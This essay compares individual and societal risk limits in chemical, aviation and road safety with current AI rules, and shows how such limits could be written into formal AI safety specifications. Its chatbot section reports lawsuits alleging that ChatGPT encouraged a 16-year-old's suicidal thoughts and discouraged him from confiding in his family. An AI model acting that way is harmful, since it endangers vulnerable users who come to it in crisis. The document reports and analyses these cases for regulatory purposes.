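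Calculated risks can also be too low if they overlook rare causes that disable several safety systems at once, especially for the largest accidents. HSE gives the example of a reactor whose main water pumps fail once in 100 years and whose shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in ten million years. But if one pump failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the shutdown system, the combined failure happens about once in 100,000 years, a hundred times as often. HSE's inspectors may therefore require backup systems that work in different ways, such as one pump with an electric motor and another with a steam turbine.

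An overlooked cause can also distort the two measures by different amounts. Suppose an overlooked cause doubles the frequency of the toxic cloud at the plant on the coast. The frequency of accidents with 110 deaths doubles too, but the risk to the nearest residents rises only from 1.5 to 2 in 100,000, because most of their risk comes from the fire. For people further away, whom only the cloud can reach, the individual risk also doubles, so the calculated figure is as wrong as the F-N curve.

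HSE thought the calculations still had some use despite such problems. It judged that human factors not otherwise included would raise the probability of a large release by less than a factor of ten. It also limited the reliability that designers could claim. In 1992 it thought one failure in 10,000 demands was the best anyone could justifiably claim for safety software, and it required a simpler, hardwired backup.

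### Nine relevant aircraft accidents

Airports are harder to model than filling stations because the hazard moves. DEGAS's *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel* (2011), advice to the Dutch government from an expert group on aviation safety, examines the contours that determine where people may build near runways. Accidents are so rare that the modellers had to use worldwide data. They started with more than 1,600 accidents and removed those that had little bearing on Dutch airports, such as crashes into mountains. Of the 75 that remained, 66 had happened on or very near the runway, so only nine were relevant to people living nearby.

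Even if all nine crashes were representative, chance alone would leave the overall accident rate uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. To draw a contour map, the analyst must also estimate how those few crashes would be distributed over many square kilometres. DEGAS concluded that nobody could validate the model, and that far from the runway a contour of 1 in a million might be almost indistinguishable from a random distribution of risk.

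Maastricht Aachen Airport shows what can happen when officials rely on such a line. In 2003, a calculation put 87 homes inside the 1-in-100,000 contour. The authorities would accept no more than 23, the result of an earlier calculation. Small changes to the model's assumptions then brought the number down to exactly 23. The airport later lengthened the runway by 150 metres at one end and moved the landing threshold 300 metres at the other, which left no homes inside the contour. But aircraft now had 150 metres less runway to land on, which made it more likely that one would run off the end. DEGAS thought the contour's position was uncertain by far more than 300 metres, so the airport had accepted a real danger to improve a calculated result.

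The calculated societal risk at Maastricht was no more stable. A new regional model gave a figure ten times higher than the model developed for Schiphol. DEGAS advised against an F-N limit for aviation because societal risk calculations combine the uncertain crash model with population data. The government had considered and rejected such a limit in 2003 because the model was too unreliable.

DEGAS preferred the British solution. Around large British airports, the government turned the calculated 1-in-100,000 risk contours into simple triangles, about 350 metres wide at the runway and 3,500 metres long, and generally prohibited new building inside them. It said it did this partly because the modelling was "necessarily imprecise". The triangles still depend on a risk calculation, but their simple shape makes it clear that they are approximate.

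An appendix by Job Smeltink of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR defends the model. He accepts that it is uncertain and can be costly to use, but argues that any other model would have the same faults. Since aircraft do endanger people near airports, he thinks officials should use the best estimate available. This is a good reason to consult the model when choosing where to build, but a weaker reason to shorten a runway to move a line by 300 metres.

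### The Dutch government's reply

The minister first responded to the Council in Boelhouwer, Heijnen and Huizinga-Heringa's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2010), a record of written parliamentary questions. She said the method was generally realistic and usually gave conservative estimates. Eight months later, the government was more cautious. In Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2011), a letter to parliament, the state secretary accepted that uncertain failure data could make the calculated risks too low as well as too high, but still considered the method suitable for deciding where to put hazardous activities.

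He rejected some of the criticism. RIVM had doubts about the British failure rates too, and the Council had not shown that the Dutch ones were wrong. The Council had also complained that the method ignored human error, since an older manual had raised the failure rate about tenfold where operators could not rule out such errors. RIVM replied that the standard rate already included the human errors that remain when normal safeguards are in place. The increase in the older manual had been a penalty for companies without those safeguards, which now had to install them before anyone could calculate the risk.

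On other points the state secretary agreed with the Council. The safety distances for filling stations were based on every tanker having a pressure relief valve, although the law did not require one. The method also gave an underground LPG tank a lower failure rate than an underground tank of non-flammable gas, because analysts represented the safety benefit of burying the LPG tank by reducing its failure rate. That reduction is hard to justify from the causes of failure.

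The letter's strongest argument was that Britain, France and Belgium ended up with safety distances similar to the Dutch ones. *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* (Lenoble, Kooi and Antoine, 2011), published later that year, supports this. It applied French and Dutch rules to the same fictitious fuel depot. The two methods used different accident scenarios, probabilities and damage estimates, but the areas where they prohibited new homes matched closely.

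Similar distances suggest that planners in both countries are being sensible, but they do not show that the calculated risks are accurate. When methods with such different assumptions give similar distances, the effects of those differences must partly cancel out. A Dutch household just outside the contour can be confident that it is about as well protected as comparable households elsewhere, but it cannot be confident that its risk is below 1 in a million.

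I think this is enough to justify enforcing a limit on individual risk, as long as the government treats the limit and the method as a pair. The prescribed method lets authorities apply the same rule to every site. If better data showed that LPG tankers exploded ten times as often as the Dutch assumed, the government would have to either keep the limit and clear homes up to 190 metres away or admit that it had been tolerating a higher risk. The case for strictly enforcing an F-N line is weaker, because population estimates and rare common causes add errors, and a slope of 2 magnifies any mistake in the number of deaths.

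### Distances, damage thresholds and good practice

Regulators can avoid a new risk calculation at every site by setting fixed distances. The Netherlands does this for most types of site under its external safety rules, including LPG filling stations. A fixed distance is easy to check and gives companies no reason to argue about inputs. But the distances for filling stations came from the same kind of calculation that the Council criticised.

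France relies more on the damage an accident could do. Lenoble and colleagues explain that French analysts mark the areas where heat, pressure or toxic gas would exceed set thresholds. For example, steady heat of 8 kilowatts per square metre corresponds to about a 5% chance of death. The analysts then count the people inside each area, so they do not need a dose-response formula to predict deaths. They also assign each accident to one of five broad probability classes instead of an exact frequency.

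Each place is assigned to one of seven zones according to the damage and the combined probability of the accidents. No new homes may be built in the four most dangerous zones. In the worst zone, the authorities also expropriate existing homes, and in the second worst, owners can require the local authority to buy their homes. These rules can protect existing residents better than Dutch practice does. An isolated house beside the fictitious depot was a problem under both methods, but only the French rules would have required its expropriation.

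Broad classes imply less precision, but they still have boundaries. The toxic cloud at the plant on the coast is in the worst French severity class because it would expose all 220 residents to a dose that kills half of them. Its frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year is exactly on the boundary between the two lowest probability classes. The plant could not get a permit if the accident were put in the higher class, but it might if the accident were put in the lower one. An error of a factor of 40 could move an accident by one or two classes.

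Rules based on consequences also depend on models and can affect large areas of land. According to a ministry note published by the Eerste Kamer (2023), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the calculated size of the attention areas met with resistance, partly because the government planned to show the areas to the public. After talking with the chemical industry's trade association, the ministry had the calculation method re-examined.

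Van Xanten and colleagues would keep quantitative analysis but use it mainly to compare options. They also suggest a Bayesian approach, which includes uncertainty in the estimate itself. Suppose an analyst considers two BLEVE frequencies equally likely: 2.5 in 10 million a year, the upper Dutch figure, and HSE's 1 in 100,000. The average is about 5 in a million, which is half the British figure but 20 times the Dutch one. Including uncertainty can therefore make a limit much harder to meet, because the higher estimate largely determines the average.

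Another alternative is to require good practice whatever the calculated risk. HSE publishes codes and guidance on what it considers reasonably practicable, and can use them as evidence against an employer in court. The Dutch state secretary pointed out that companies had to use the best available techniques even if these hardly changed the calculated risk. Such rules can reward the maintenance and design improvements that Safeti-NL leaves out.

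Good practice is hardest to define for new technologies, which are also the hardest to model. At a RIVM meeting in March 2025, experts discussed electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. Some participants said that standard models such as Safeti-NL were unsuitable for modelling the risks, and according to the notes, nobody could calculate the effects of detonations inside buildings. One question was how to choose between safety measures when a quantitative risk analysis is impossible. Experts were drafting design rules, but these were still largely qualitative.

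## Which of the two limits current AI rules contain

AI developers have even fewer failure records to work from than electrolyser designers, and their products change every few months. Lawmakers have still had to decide which harms from AI count as catastrophic. American states have mostly done so by naming a number of casualties in one incident. A societal limit also needs a maximum frequency for such incidents, which these states have not set. They have also not limited the risk an AI system may impose on one person.

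### More than 50 people in one incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in over $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

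- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, including the threshold of "more than fifty people". The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law takes effect on the same day, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition virtually identical. An earlier draft of SB 53, as summarised by the California State Assembly, set the threshold higher, at more than 100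 people, and the original bill in the New York State Senate set it at 100 or more.

The figure of 50 looks like HSE's criterion, but HSE counts only deaths and attaches a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The American definition uses the word "material" in place of a frequency, so it would fix a position on the horizontal axis of an F-N graph but not on the vertical axis. If two developers each put the chance of such an incident at 1 in 2,000 a year, one could call the risk material and the other negligible, and the definition contains no figure that would settle the disagreement.

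Neither law forbids a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, but they choose their own thresholds. In New York, a developer that violates its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines what developers have to study, but not how safe they have to be. *An Act to amend the general business law*, a New York State Senate bill still in committee in May 2026, would go further by requiring minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", but it would leave regulators to decide what is unreasonable.

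Both laws address the death of one person, but only after it has happened. Developers must report a loss of control over a model, or theft of or tampering with one, if it causes "death or bodily injury". They have 15 days to do so in California and 72 hours in New York. These provisions may not cover a chatbot that harms a user in an ordinary conversation, because it is not obvious that anyone has lost control of it. The catastrophic-risk definition would not cover such harm either, even if 1,000 users died this way, because each death would be a separate incident.

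### European rules and company policies

The EU's AI Act contains no casualty figure. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A "systemic risk" is one specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health and safety, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

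A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can express these estimates in words such as "moderate". They also write and justify their own acceptance criteria, normally as tiers of model capability. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable with a safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release.

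The code requires companies to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each separate one. That guards against the process engineers' mistake of comparing the risk of one accident with a limit meant for the total risk. But the total is hard to judge if companies rate each risk only in words such as "low" and "moderate", which can't be added. With numbers, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of one disaster and a 1-in-20,000 chance of another add up to 1.5 in 10,000.

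The European rules address harm to individuals more than the American ones do. Companies that follow the code must report within 10 days if a model is involved in one person's death, and within 15 days if it is involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The code also lists public mental health among the risks that companies should consider when identifying systemic risks. But it sets no maximum for the risk to any one person.

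The leading companies' own definitions start at much larger disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even 2,000 people would be about 40 times the Californian figure. OpenAI set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safeguards for smaller harms. Its standard is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). This is closer in form to ALARP than to a limit. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. That document applies the statutory phrase "foreseeable and material risks" to severe harm. OpenAI (2026) says that the earlier framework remains the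 foundation.

Anthropic's policy also covers catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version listed capability levels and the protections each would require, with the aim of keeping catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. In February 2026 it substantially rewrote the policy, which it described as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

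| | People harmed | Probability | Death of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | more than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | no figure ("foreseeable and material") | must be reported in some cases |
| EU code of practice | no figure | estimated by the company, in words or numbers | must be reported within ten days |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | thousands killed or gravely injured | no figure | not covered by the definition |

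All of these rules resemble a societal limit more than an individual one, but none is a full societal limit, because none sets a maximum acceptable frequency.

### Should regulators add the missing probability?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies should set a limit on how likely a given harm may be, but not rely on that limit alone. They distinguish these risk thresholds from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, because testing what a model does is easier than estimating how many people it will kill. But the danger of a capability depends on the setting, so a capability threshold may be needlessly strict if few people want to misuse the capability or society has good defences.

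They propose working backwards from an acceptable risk to a capability. Suppose a government decides that attacks made possible by a model may kill 50 or more people at most once in 5,000 years, and suppose 100 people a year would seriously attempt such an attack. Each attempt may then have at most a 2-in-a-million chance of success. The developer would look for the level of capability at which the chance rises above that, and require stronger safeguards before a model reaches it.

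The same example shows why the three authors would let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. If 300 volunteers tried a harmless version of the task and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, which is 5,000 times the permitted rate. The developer would therefore also have to rely on judgements about the other steps in an attack. The number of people who would attempt one is also a guess, and if it is ten times too low, so is the calculated risk.

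The paper argues for using such thresholds anyway, largely for the sake of consistency and honesty. A company that applies the same threshold to cyberattacks and biological weapons can see whether it is spending too much on one and too little on the other. Stating the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once a model is ready to release, that the risk is acceptable after all. But thresholds also reward low risk estimates, as the recalculated contours at Maastricht Aachen Airport showed.

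Borrowing numbers from other industries would also require choosing a unit. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. If a chatbot had a billion conversations a day, a limit of one fatal failure per billion conversations would permit 365 deaths a year.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose thresholds for a wider set of harms. Their first draft covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After consulting outsiders, they added harms that build up gradually, including discrimination and economic disruption, because they came to think that serious damage was most likely to come from the combined effect of many systems in important roles. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety for what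 nobody can yet estimate. Their thresholds cover harms that a count of deaths per incident would miss, but a threshold for total discrimination or job losses would not limit how much of the damage falls on one person.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a sharper criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that society already has risk thresholds for safety-critical systems, and that AI developers are weakening them by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr distinguished a societal scale of value from an individual one, on which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. He thought democracies used a mixture of the two, while autocracies and armies relied too heavily on the societal scale.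 Khlaaf and Myers West believe American AI policy is now moving towards the same overreliance.

The laws support their complaint about who decides, since California, New York and the EU code all let developers choose their own thresholds. Their use of Starr is less convincing as an argument against societal limits. Starr disliked how autocracies decided almost automatically on the basis of expected harm, and F-N lines exist partly because expected harm is an incomplete measure. The established thresholds they defend also include an individual limit. Starr suggested an upper bound for nuclear power of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the figure HSE later chose for the public.

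By April 2026 the field had still not agreed on how to set acceptance criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists tying these criteria to actual harms instead of capabilities as an unsolved problem. It notes that capability tests are a poor guide to risks that do not show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

They also worry about measuring only "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. Companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. HSE's planning advice had the same weakness when it judged each new housing estate without counting the people already living nearby. A fixed limit on either individual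 or societal risk would not drift in this way.

### A few people among hundreds of millions

Chatbots are a difficult case for rules that count casualties per incident, because they talk to people one at a time. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represented roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

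The figures show how large a vulnerable group can be while barely affecting an average. They do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many of these users were presumably in distress before they opened the program, and it may have helped some of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot raised the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for a fixed group of 1.2 million vulnerable users and did not affect other users. It would cause 120 deaths a year. Averaged over 800 million people, the added risk would be 1.5 in 10 million, well below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But for each person in the vulnerable group, the added risk would equal the British maximum for the public. The deaths would occur one at a time, so they would not meet California's definition of a catastrophe or OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

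If the same chatbot also prevented 150 suicides among other users, total deaths would fall, and someone who wanted only to minimise expected deaths would approve of it. The equity argument would still be a reason to object on behalf of the people whose risk had gone up, especially if the company could protect them cheaply.

Several families have alleged in court that chatbots caused this kind of harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle suits by several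 families, including the family of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, so the allegations in those suits were left undecided.

Lawsuits cannot establish how common such harm is, but they make a company answer for what happened to a particular person. A regulator could consider individuals before they are harmed by adapting a method from chemical and nuclear safety, which assesses the risk to a hypothetical person who never leaves a house beside the plant. For a chatbot, that person might be a 15-year-old in a suicidal crisis who talks to it for hours every night, and the regulator would ask how much the chatbot changes that child's risk. This would be very hard to estimate, and as with the landlords who skipped gas checks, a duty to take cheap precautions might protect more people than a numerical limit would.

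### Safer roads, but for whom?

Automated vehicles raise the same problem, but the statistics are better because police and insurers already record crashes. In a hypothetical city, 80 people a year die in cars and 20 die on foot or on bicycles. After automated cars replace human drivers, 20 die in cars and 30 die on foot or on bicycles. Total deaths have halved, but pedestrians and cyclists as a group face 50% more risk, and they gain least from riding in the new cars. An F-N curve would not show this if the victims died in separate crashes.

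Some evidence gives a reason to check for it. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian-detection programs and found that the programs missed children more often than adults. However, they tested the software on photographs, and a real vehicle may have other sensors and may slow down when detection is uncertain. Results from the road are more encouraging. In a 2025 study, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. So far, pedestrians and cyclists seem to have benefited as groups, but such broad categories could hide a higher risk for children or wheelchair users.

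The rules for automated vehicles mostly compare them with human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for principles under which the vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer overall. A fleet could meet both requirements while making some road users less safe. In 2017 a German government ethics commission asked for a "positive balance of risks" compared with human driving, but it put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations.

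Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical AI because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to rely on the average alone, but a weaker reason to ignore the comparison with human drivers, who also expose pedestrians to a risk they did not choose. A regulator could require both fewer deaths overall and that no group of road users becomes worse off, provided crash records are detailed enough to show who was hit.

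## Writing both limits into a formal AI safety specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI systems should prove a numerical bound on harm, rather than rely, as developers usually do, on tests having found no serious failure. The proposal needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

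Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set the required level of safety with a "societal risk curve", an idea borrowed from older industries and much like an F-N limit line. Their definition requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", ideally chosen by collective deliberation. The definition doesn't mention a separate limit on each person's risk, although the formal languages they recommend can express one.

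ARIA, a British public research funder, has supported work on the idea since 2024 in a programme that Dalrymple first directed. It cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for the programme because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, that ARIA had moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking formal models. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and later ones may include medical devices. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to check the specifications and assumptions.

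### Three caps as formulas

Let Dᵢ be 1 if an AI system causes the death of person i during a year, and 0 if it does not. Let D be the sum over everyone, which is the total number of deaths. With E for expected value and P for probability, the three possible caps are:

- expected deaths: E[D] ≤ m
- individual risk: P(Dᵢ = 1) ≤ r for every person i
- societal risk: P(D ≥ n) ≤ C/n^α for every n from some starting size.

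For the Dutch limits, r is 1 in a million, C is 0.001, α is 2 and n starts at ten.

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a specification as a function that gives each combination of AI system and world model a value between 0 and 1. The system passes if the value is in a permitted range. The highest individual risk and each P(D ≥ n) are already between 0 and 1. Expected deaths can exceed 1, so whoever writes the specification has to divide them by the population size. This gives the average individual risk, which is why a cap on expected deaths cannot protect someone whose risk is far above average.

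The formula for societal risk differs slightly from an F-N limit because it counts all deaths in a year rather than the deaths in each accident. If 100 million patients each had an independent 1-in-a-million risk, about 100 would die every year. P(D ≥ 10) would be close to 1 even though no accident killed more than one person. To reproduce the Dutch line exactly, the world model would have to assign each death to an accident, and the specification would cap the yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths.

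Deciding which deaths belong to one accident is easy for an explosion, which has a time and a place. But a faulty dosing rule might kill patients in different hospitals over several months, and someone would have to decide whether those deaths counted as one accident. Limiting total deaths per year avoids the question, but a system with very many users could then exceed the limit because of unconnected deaths.

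### The cost of checking each cap

Verifiers often represent a system as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. If the AI system or the people around it could act in several ways, the model becomes a Markov decision process, and the verifier has to find the most dangerous way they could act.

Expected deaths are the easiest to check. The analyst counts each death as 1, and the expected total is the solution to a set of linear equations, as *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) explains. Expected deaths can be added across patients even when the deaths are connected, so the analyst can model one patient at a time.

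For individual risk, the verifier calculates the probability of reaching a state in which a particular patient is dead. Probabilistic computation tree logic, one of the languages that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, is designed for statements about such probabilities. The limit for patient i can be written as P≤r [◇ deadᵢ], where ◇ means "at some point". A verifier can check this limit in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The verifier must run a million checks for a million patients, but patients who are alike in every relevant way can share one.

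Societal risk is harder to check because the verifier needs the probability of each possible total. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies the equivalent problem of whether a project will stay within its budget with a given probability. It proves that, even for Markov chains without loops, this problem is at least as hard as any in NP, a class that includes many difficult scheduling and routing problems. For general Markov decision processes, the worst-case time grows exponentially.

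These results are less discouraging for deaths than for money. The difficulty comes partly from large costs, because a 30-digit number is quick to write down but impossible to count up to, whereas deaths cannot exceed the population. The analyst can add a death counter to each state and stop counting at the largest n in the specification, a method Haase and Kiefer also describe. For limits up to 10,000 deaths, this makes the model about 10,000 times larger. The patients must all be in the same model, though, and the analyst must group similar ones together, because a model that recorded separately whether each of a million patients was alive would have 2^1,000,000 states.

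The verifier can cover every n with a small set of checks, because P(D ≥ n), like an F-N curve, never rises as n increases. It can check n = 10, 20, 40 and so on, comparing each probability with the limit line's value at the next number in the series. Seventeen checks cover every death toll from ten to a million, although this method makes the Dutch limit up to four times stricter.

Simulation is another option. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to bound the error in a whole distribution. After k simulated years, the error in P(D ≥ n) is at most √(1.84/k) for every n at once, with 95% confidence. Reducing the error to 1 in a million would take about 1.8 trillion simulated years. That is precise enough to check the Dutch limit at ten deaths, which is 1 in 100,000, but not at 10,000 deaths, where the limit is 1 in 100 billion. Checking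 the limits for the largest disasters therefore requires a proof, or methods that simulate rare events more often.

### Three systems with one expected death a year

Suppose an AI system chooses drug doses for a million patients, and its specification allows one expected death a year. Developers propose three designs:

- Design X gives 100 patients with a rare condition a 1% risk of death each year, and doesn't endanger anyone else.
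- Design Y gives every patient an independent risk of 1 in a million a year.
- Design Z relies on a drug database that all the patients share. Once in 10,000 years, a fault in the database kills 10,000 patients at random.

| | Design X | Design Y | Design Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest individual risk | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of ten or more deaths in a year | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
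| Chance of 10,000 or more deaths in a year | 0 | practically 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch individual limit | exceeded by a factor of 10,000 | just met | just met |
| Dutch line | met | met | exceeded by a factor of up to 10 million |

(The figures for Design X assume that the 100 patients' deaths are independent.)

All three designs meet the cap on expected deaths, but only Design Y meets both Dutch limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually express the risk they will tolerate as probability multiplied by severity. The three designs are equally good under that rule. For the near future, the framework suggests describing scenarios and attaching a probability to each, which could rule out Design Z if someone thought to include a database fault.

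Under the British figures, Design X exceeds the maximum individual risk for the public by a factor of 100. Design Z meets HSE's 50-death criterion as written, because its accidents happen half as often as the criterion allows. It fails only if the specification extends the criterion along a line with slope 1, in which case Design Z exceeds the line by a factor of 100. Design Y would also fail if that line started at a single death, because its chance of killing at least one patient in a year is 63% and the line allows 1%.

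A specification could also replace the line with a single number that caps the average result in the worst fraction of cases. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) analyses how to verify such a cap, alone or together with a cap on the overall average. In the worst 1 in 10,000 years, Design Z kills 10,000 patients, while Designs X and Y each kill about seven on average. A cap of 100 deaths would therefore reject Design Z, but the specification would still need an individual limit to reject Design X.

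### The condition and the shared cause

A verifier can miss these problems if the world model omits a relevant variable. Suppose the model of Design X does not include the rare condition. One patient in 10,000 has it, and those patients have a 1% risk, so the model assigns every patient the average risk of 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million. The verifier then proves that the design meets the individual limit. The proof is mathematically correct, but 100 people have 10,000 times the permitted risk.

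To reveal the problem, the world model needs a variable for the condition and a separate risk for each of its values:

P(death | condition) = 0.01

P(death | no condition) = 0

Checking the model's forecasts might not expose the omission, because the model correctly predicts an average of one death a year with or without the extra variable. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, makes the more general point that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to rely on.

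For Design Z, the missing variable is the state of the database:

P(database becomes faulty during the year) = 0.0001

P(a given patient dies | faulty database) = 0.01

P(a given patient dies | working database) = 0

A model without this variable can still give each patient the correct risk of 1 in a million. But if it treats the deaths as independent, it puts the chance of ten or more deaths at 1 in 9 million instead of 1 in 10,000.

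Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model describes the human body and the environmental factors that affect disease. A detailed model of this kind could include the rare condition in Design X, but it would reveal the fault in Design Z only if it also described the software and data that patients share.

A cautious developer might avoid assuming how the patients' risks are connected. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, a world model can contain a set of probability distributions, and the developer can require the system to pass under all of them. They suggest modelling people this way too, because human behaviour is too complicated to predict. But if the model fixes only each patient's risk and allows any pattern of shared deaths, the chance of ten or more deaths could be as high as 1 in 10 even in Design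 Y, which is 10,000 times the Dutch limit.

The developer of Design Y must therefore show that each patient is safe and also give evidence that no single cause could harm many patients at once. Having a second copy of the AI model check the doses would provide little of this evidence, because both copies could make the same mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model by how much safety they could provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. It might predict deaths well, but an auditor could not tell whether it had represented the condition or the database. Models that state causes explicitly, and that human experts have fully audited, rank higher.

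### Choosing hypothetical patients

Whoever writes the specification has to decide which facts about a person the model uses to calculate "every person's probability of death". If the model included every detail of a patient's body, the calculated risk might be close to 0 or 1, and hardly any useful drug could pass. If it included no details, everyone would have the average risk.

HSE deals with this by defining several hypothetical persons for the same hazard. At a nuclear site, these might include a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats a lot of the most contaminated local food, and someone who stays at the most exposed spot throughout an accident. For the dosing system, the list could include a patient with kidney failure, a pregnant patient, and a child whose weight a nurse entered in the wrong units. The specification would then require P(death | type h) ≤ r for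 every type h on the list. HSE also checks whether real people fit the types, and may demand stricter measures if they do not.

No list of patient groups can cover everyone, because twenty yes-or-no characteristics give more than a million combinations, more than the number of patients. Medical records also contain too little data to show that the risk in a small group is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that the risk in a group of 100 people is below 1 in a million a year, researchers would need about 30,000 years without a death. So the developer has to rely on knowledge of how the drug works, or on a simple precaution such as a low maximum dose for patients with unusual test results.

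A specification can also set a stricter limit for vulnerable people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of American oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals or prisons are affected. In medicine, however, vulnerable patients may need the treatment most. Suppose the 100 patients endangered by Design X would each have a 5% yearly risk of death without the drug. The design would then prevent four deaths a year among them, and a strict limit could stop them from getting the drug.

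Ammann gives the example of a specification that bounds the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Design X would meet that standard but might fail if compared with a doctor who tested for the condition and avoided the risk altogether. Dalrymple and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of well-being, which depends on the context, so whoever writes the specification still has to choose whether the baseline is doing nothing or good medical practice.

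### One allowance for many copies

Suppose 2,000 hospitals each use Design Z for 500 patients, and each checks only its own copy against the Dutch line. A database fault would kill about five patients per hospital. If the fault occurs, a given hospital has about a 3% chance of losing ten or more patients, which makes the annual chance of such a loss about 3 in a million. The line allows 10 in a million, so every hospital passes, even though a single fault would kill about 10,000 people across the country.

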